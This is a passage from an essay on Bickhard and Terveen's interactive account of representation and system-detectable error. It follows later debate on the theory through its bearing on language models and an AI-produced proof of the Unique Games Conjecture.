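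## The proposed alternative and the debate since 1995

A network that would run the same way whichever name its numbers stood for cannot detect from its own workings that it has the wrong name. Bickhard and Terveen's alternative, interactive representation, starts from systems that can discover such mistakes. They proposed that a system's internal states have content because they indicate which further interactions with the world are possible. The system can find out that an indication was wrong by acting on it.

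### T77 and T94

The book's example has two subsystems, T77 and T94. T77 interacts with the environment and finishes in one of two internal states, S13 or S120. T94 pursues a goal, using one strategy if T77 ended in S13 and another if it ended in S120.

Suppose T77 closes a robot's gripper on whatever is in front of it. T77 ends in S13 if the fingers stop against something hard and in S120 if the object gives way. T94 then tries to lift the object, gripping it firmly after S13 and loosely after S120.

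When T77 finishes, the robot has sorted its surroundings into two kinds, those that lead to S13 and those that lead to S120. Bickhard calls this differentiation, and by itself it is only a correspondence, like the bend in a thermostat's strip. T94 adds content. Because S13 leads T94 to use a firm grip, being in S13 indicates that a firm grip should work here. If the robot grips firmly and gets no closer to its goal, the indication was wrong, and the robot can register the failure without an observer.

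Bickhard and Terveen treat a goal as a functional switch. T94 might keep working while the load on its arm stays below a certain level and stop once the load exceeds it, which requires no description of a cup. If T94's goal were instead a thought such as "the cup is in the air", it would need content, and the theory would be circular, explaining representations by goals and goals by representations. A system's goals can use representations once it has them, but its first goals have to work without any.

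A simpler system could let S13 trigger the firm grip directly. In *Whither Representation?*, Bickhard allows that triggers are enough in simple cases, but a trigger works well only if the action it sets off is reliably right. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue, but if it also sees a hawk's shadow, it should jump into the water instead. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard argues from this case that a system must be able to indicate an action without starting it, and must also indicate the likely outcomes so that it can use them to choose what to do.

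### Why the system must be able to detect the error

Philosophers widely accept that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Bickhard sets a stricter standard, system-detectable error, which requires that the system itself be able to discover the mistake. Suppose a pebble triggers a frog's response to flies. A theory based on evolution can count this as an error, but the frog cannot compare the pebble with what its ancestors ate. On the interactive account, the frog can detect the error if it fails to reach the internal state that normally follows swallowing a fly.

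Bickhard supports the standard with an argument about learning. A system that cannot detect its own representational errors cannot correct them, so whatever looks like learning in it must come from its design. He connects this to an old sceptical argument that people can check their representations of the world only against other representations, and so can never know whether any are accurate. He thinks this argument is sound for encodings. A failed action gives a different kind of check, because the system needs no second description of the world to notice that the expected result has not occurred.

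This is Bickhard's best independent reason for requiring that content be available to the system that has it, but it does not establish the requirement for every case. An animal that stops doing whatever hurts it learns from its errors without anticipating anything, and a person can hold a belief about the distant past that no action would ever test. Bickhard asks only that error be detectable potentially and in general, which allows for untestable beliefs but makes the standard harder to apply.

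### How far this is from designation

Relative to T94, S13 designates the object's hardness by Newell's 1980 definition, because T94's behaviour, given S13, depends on how hard the object is. The two theories have more in common. Bickhard writes in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* that a representation's only possible function inside a system is to select the system's further activities, and Newell could have agreed with most of that claim.

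Designation connects a state to something its effects depend on, while an indication connects it to what should happen if the system acts. When the fox at dusk sets off the symbol CAT, the symbol depends on the fox, so Newell's definition gives no clear reason to call CAT a mistake. On the interactive account, CAT might indicate that stroking will lead to the internal state that purring usually produces. If the fox bites instead and that state does not occur, the system can repeat the action, try a different one or begin to learn.

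The content this produces is rather thin. A fox tame enough to produce the expected state would make the indication true, so CAT here is closer to "strokable thing" than to "cat". A failure also doesn't show what caused it. Bickhard says only that at least one of the interaction's presuppositions was false. When the gripper drops a glass, the glass may have been wet or the motor worn.

A symbol system with feedback could do all this. A programmer can store the state that should follow each action, run the action and branch if the result differs. IMPROV, the Soar system from the same year as the book, did something close to this with its knowledge of actions. Bickhard himself describes indication in terms of pointers. A privileged location holds pointers to the subsystems that the system could run now, and other pointers link each subsystem to the internal states in which it might end. In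 a computer, a pointer is a memory address, so his mechanism is the symbol access that Newell admired.

Bickhard can consistently say that an address has no content but that a suitable arrangement of addresses, actions and checks has content. But then a physical symbol system with that arrangement could have interactive representations, and Newell and Simon had left open how such a system should be organised.

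### Does "indication" already assume content?

The word "indication" suggests that a state already gives the system information, and Bickhard concedes that his account would be circular if a system had to represent external outcomes in order to expect them. He avoids this by making the expected outcomes internal. T94 needs a pointer to the state the arm enters when the load is high, and a link between that pointer and the firm-grip routine. It does not have to expect the glass to rise. After the lift, the arm has either entered the state or not. This fact about how the machine is working can change what the machine does next without the machine representing anything.

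The conditions that the indication presupposes connect it to the outside world. A firm grip, for example, will end in the expected state only if the object is rigid, dry and light enough. The robot has no description of these conditions, but Bickhard says that the system represents them implicitly.

The reply removes the circularity, but whether it yields representation is more doubtful. Bickhard denies that a cell's receptor represents anything when a poison fools it, because he thinks the cell can be described only in functional terms. A sceptic could say the same of the gripper. The robot detects a mismatch between a pointer and a state, and it seems that only an observer who knows about the glass could call this a mistake about the glass. Bickhard himself made this complaint about thermostats. His best answer is that the robot's expectation can fail and the robot can use the failure,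 whereas nothing in the receptor can turn out wrong for the cell. Even so, he asks less of the robot than he asked of his opponents' systems, which had to know what their symbols corresponded to. The robot knows only which internal outcome to expect and nothing about rigidity.

The account also covers some very simple devices. A boiler controller might light the burner, wait ten minutes for the temperature reading to rise, and shut off the gas if it does not. This controller has an expected outcome and a way of detecting failure, so by the standard of the 1998 paper it seems to have a primitive representation.

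Other theories of content also have trouble with devices like this. In *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, Salay (2021) examines a proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who reserves content for systems that pursue an outcome persistently and despite obstacles, such as a rat that takes a detour to reach food, but not a thermostat. Salay objects that the rat's neural activity could lose its relation to the food and still have a function in the rat, so the immediate physical causes produce its behavior and theorists add the content. Bickhard can partly answer this kind of objection, because when a gripper's expectations no longer fit its surroundings, its lifts start to fail, and those failures change what it does.

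### Objects, numbers and things that are absent

Expecting a grip to work is much simpler than thinking about a toy block or the number three. To explain how a system could represent objects, Bickhard adapts an idea from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. A child can look at a toy block from several sides, turn it over, drop it, throw it or chew it. Each of these possibilities indicates all the others, sometimes through an intermediate step such as turning the block to see its far side. The whole set remains available through many changes, such as when the child carries the block across the room or puts it in the toy box, but not after somebody burns or crushes it. For Bickhard, the simplest representation of an object is a set of possibilities that are linked and stable in this way.

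The same links can apply beyond the present situation. Suppose the robot has learned that things hard enough to produce S13 also ring when it taps them. It can keep this link for months without meeting a hard object. Bickhard argues that such a link is explicit knowledge about possible environments, although the robot has no description of either kind of thing. Links can chain and branch to form large webs of such knowledge.

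Bickhard bases the representation of numbers on the system's own activity, which has more abstract properties than the things it acts on. If a system repeats a routine three times before an internal test stops it, "three" is a property of that interaction. To represent three, rather than just do something three times, the system would also need a way to detect this property of its activity.

Bickhard offers these as sketches, and they show, as he intended, that objects and numbers do not rule out the approach from the start. But they do not explain how people can think about this particular block rather than an exact duplicate, since a duplicate swapped in overnight would offer the child all the same possibilities. Thoughts about Julius Caesar are even harder to explain, because nobody can interact with him. A chain of indications might run through books and monuments, but something would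 have to make the thought about Caesar rather than the books. Bickhard raised a similar difficulty for correspondences, which connect a single state to too many things.

### Reviews and restatements

Shalin (2000) reviewed the book in *Minds and Machines*. Shalin cites works including Newell's writings on problem spaces, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance*, and a paper by Simon, Pat Langley and Gary Bradshaw on BACON, a program for rediscovering chemistry. The BACON paper is relevant to how much a symbol system can discover.

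Bickhard later extended the theory well beyond artificial intelligence. In *The Interactivist Model*, he explains that his original account of representation did not fit the standard theories in neighbouring fields, such as those of language, so he had to either give up the account or replace those theories. His replacements eventually included a metaphysics in which the world consists of processes rather than particles or unchanging stuff.

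The metaphysics matters to the dispute because the interactive account depends on emergence. If rearranging existing parts can never produce anything new, no arrangement of switches and pointers will produce content. Bickhard answers two arguments that seem to rule out emergence.

One of them comes from David Hume, who held that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. On the usual reading, a valid conclusion can contain a new term only if it is defined using terms in the premises. One can then replace new terms with their definitions until only the original factual terms are left. Bickhard replies that some definitions do not allow this. David Hilbert's axioms for geometry define their terms through the relations between them, so no individual term has a phrase that can replace it.

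The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that all causal power belongs to the smallest physical parts. If a larger structure seems to cause something, either its parts already account for the effect or the structure adds a cause that physics leaves out. Bickhard answers that Kim assumes a world of particles, whereas modern physics describes fields, whose effects depend partly on how they are organised. He argues that if organisation has causal effects at the smallest scale, it can have them at larger scales too.

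If these replies succeed, they allow for emergence, but they do not show that anticipating an outcome and checking for it is the organisation that produces content. The case for that claim still rests on the interactive account.

*The Interactivist Model* also gives Bickhard's notion of function a basis in thermodynamics, a subject the 1998 paper had set aside. Living things are processes that last only while they stay far from equilibrium with their surroundings, so their persistence needs explaining. This could distinguish the frog from the boiler controller, because repeated failures to catch flies threaten the frog's existence, while a failed ignition is a problem only for the people in the house. But if representation requires a system whose own survival is at stake, adding expectations and checks to an ordinary computer will not be enough.

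Bickhard (2025) brought these positions together in *The Whole Person*, a systematic book on minds and persons. He still criticizes encoding assumptions, and in a description of the book he writes that they have been central for more than 2,000 years, with few challenges.

### Language models

Bickhard and Terveen do not appear to have published anything applying their argument to language models. Others have drawn on Bickhard's work in debates about computers and AI. For example, Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, cite him on process metaphysics, which they think requires dynamic models of cognition.

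Bishop and Nasuto (2026) are closer to the 1995 argument. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, they argue against the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind. They discuss a robot whose sensors turn light or pressure into voltages, which a converter turns into numbers. The robot's program handles only the numbers, and Bishop and Nasuto conclude that even with sensors and motors it is as cut off from the world as Searle's man in the room. They cite Bickhard to support the claim that even a computation carried out by nerve cells gives its states no significance of their own. However, their subject is consciousness, which they tie to metabolism, while Bickhard's argument about encodings does not depend on a theory of consciousness. In his paper on building a machine with content, Bickhard was also optimistic about the prospect.

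*Transforming Agency* (2024) takes a similar view without relying on the argument about encodings. It argues that an agent risks falling apart unless it acts, and that this gives the agent standards of its own. A language model's standard comes from outside, from the error measure its developers use to train it. The paper also claims that models never detect their mistakes unless somebody prompts them. This second claim is out of date, since models that work as agents now routinely run a program, read the error message and correct the code without a person's help. The claim about where the standard comes from is unaffected.

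Language models get a mixed result on Bickhard's test, though this is inferred from his work and he has not said it himself. In basic training, a model predicts the next word, and a procedure outside the model compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model. An agent that writes a program, expects it to pass a test and changes course when it fails comes much closer to detecting its own error, if the model, its working notes and the test together count as the system. *Transforming Agency* notes that it is hard to tell what the system is in such cases. The agent fails if it must also satisfy Bickhard's later, thermodynamic account of function, because its persistence does not depend on whether the program passes.

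Those who tie understanding to living bodies also have to explain how language models use language so well. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* poses a dilemma: either the models can make sense of things without a biological body, or using language competently does not require making sense of anything. Bickhard's theory is compatible with either answer, depending on whether an agent's failed expectations are enough for representational content.

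### New ideas in mathematics

Bickhard and Terveen also claimed that combining existing encodings cannot produce genuinely new ideas. As an example, they argued that the history of mathematics contains ideas that could not have come from recombining earlier ones. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. It came with a version in Lean, a formal language for proofs that a computer can check. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. If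 Moshkovitz is right, the proof is evidence against Bickhard and Terveen's claim as a prediction about what machines can do.

Bickhard and Terveen could not easily exempt neural networks from their claim, since Bickhard counts what a network learns as another set of correspondences. They could say instead that the construction is not new in their sense, because the Lean version spells it out in terms the language already had. But mathematicians can in principle write nearly all modern mathematics in Lean. By that standard, people have hardly ever had a new mathematical idea either, and the history of mathematics no longer illustrates the claim.

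The proof does not settle where the model's symbols get their content. Lean can check the proof without representing anything, and the proof would be just as correct if the model that found it represented nothing. The model learned from text that people wrote, and people read what it produced, so its symbols may get their content from human readers, as Morse code does. Or the symbols may have content for the model itself, perhaps because it can try a line of proof, find that it fails and try another.

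The proof does not straightforwardly support Newell and Simon either. A language model mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, few of which are symbols in their sense. Their account describes part of what happens, because the model runs on a general-purpose computer and the text it generates and then takes as input is a symbol structure. But they wanted symbol structures to explain intelligence, and the model's choice of each next word depends on billions of trained numbers that nobody wrote as expressions.
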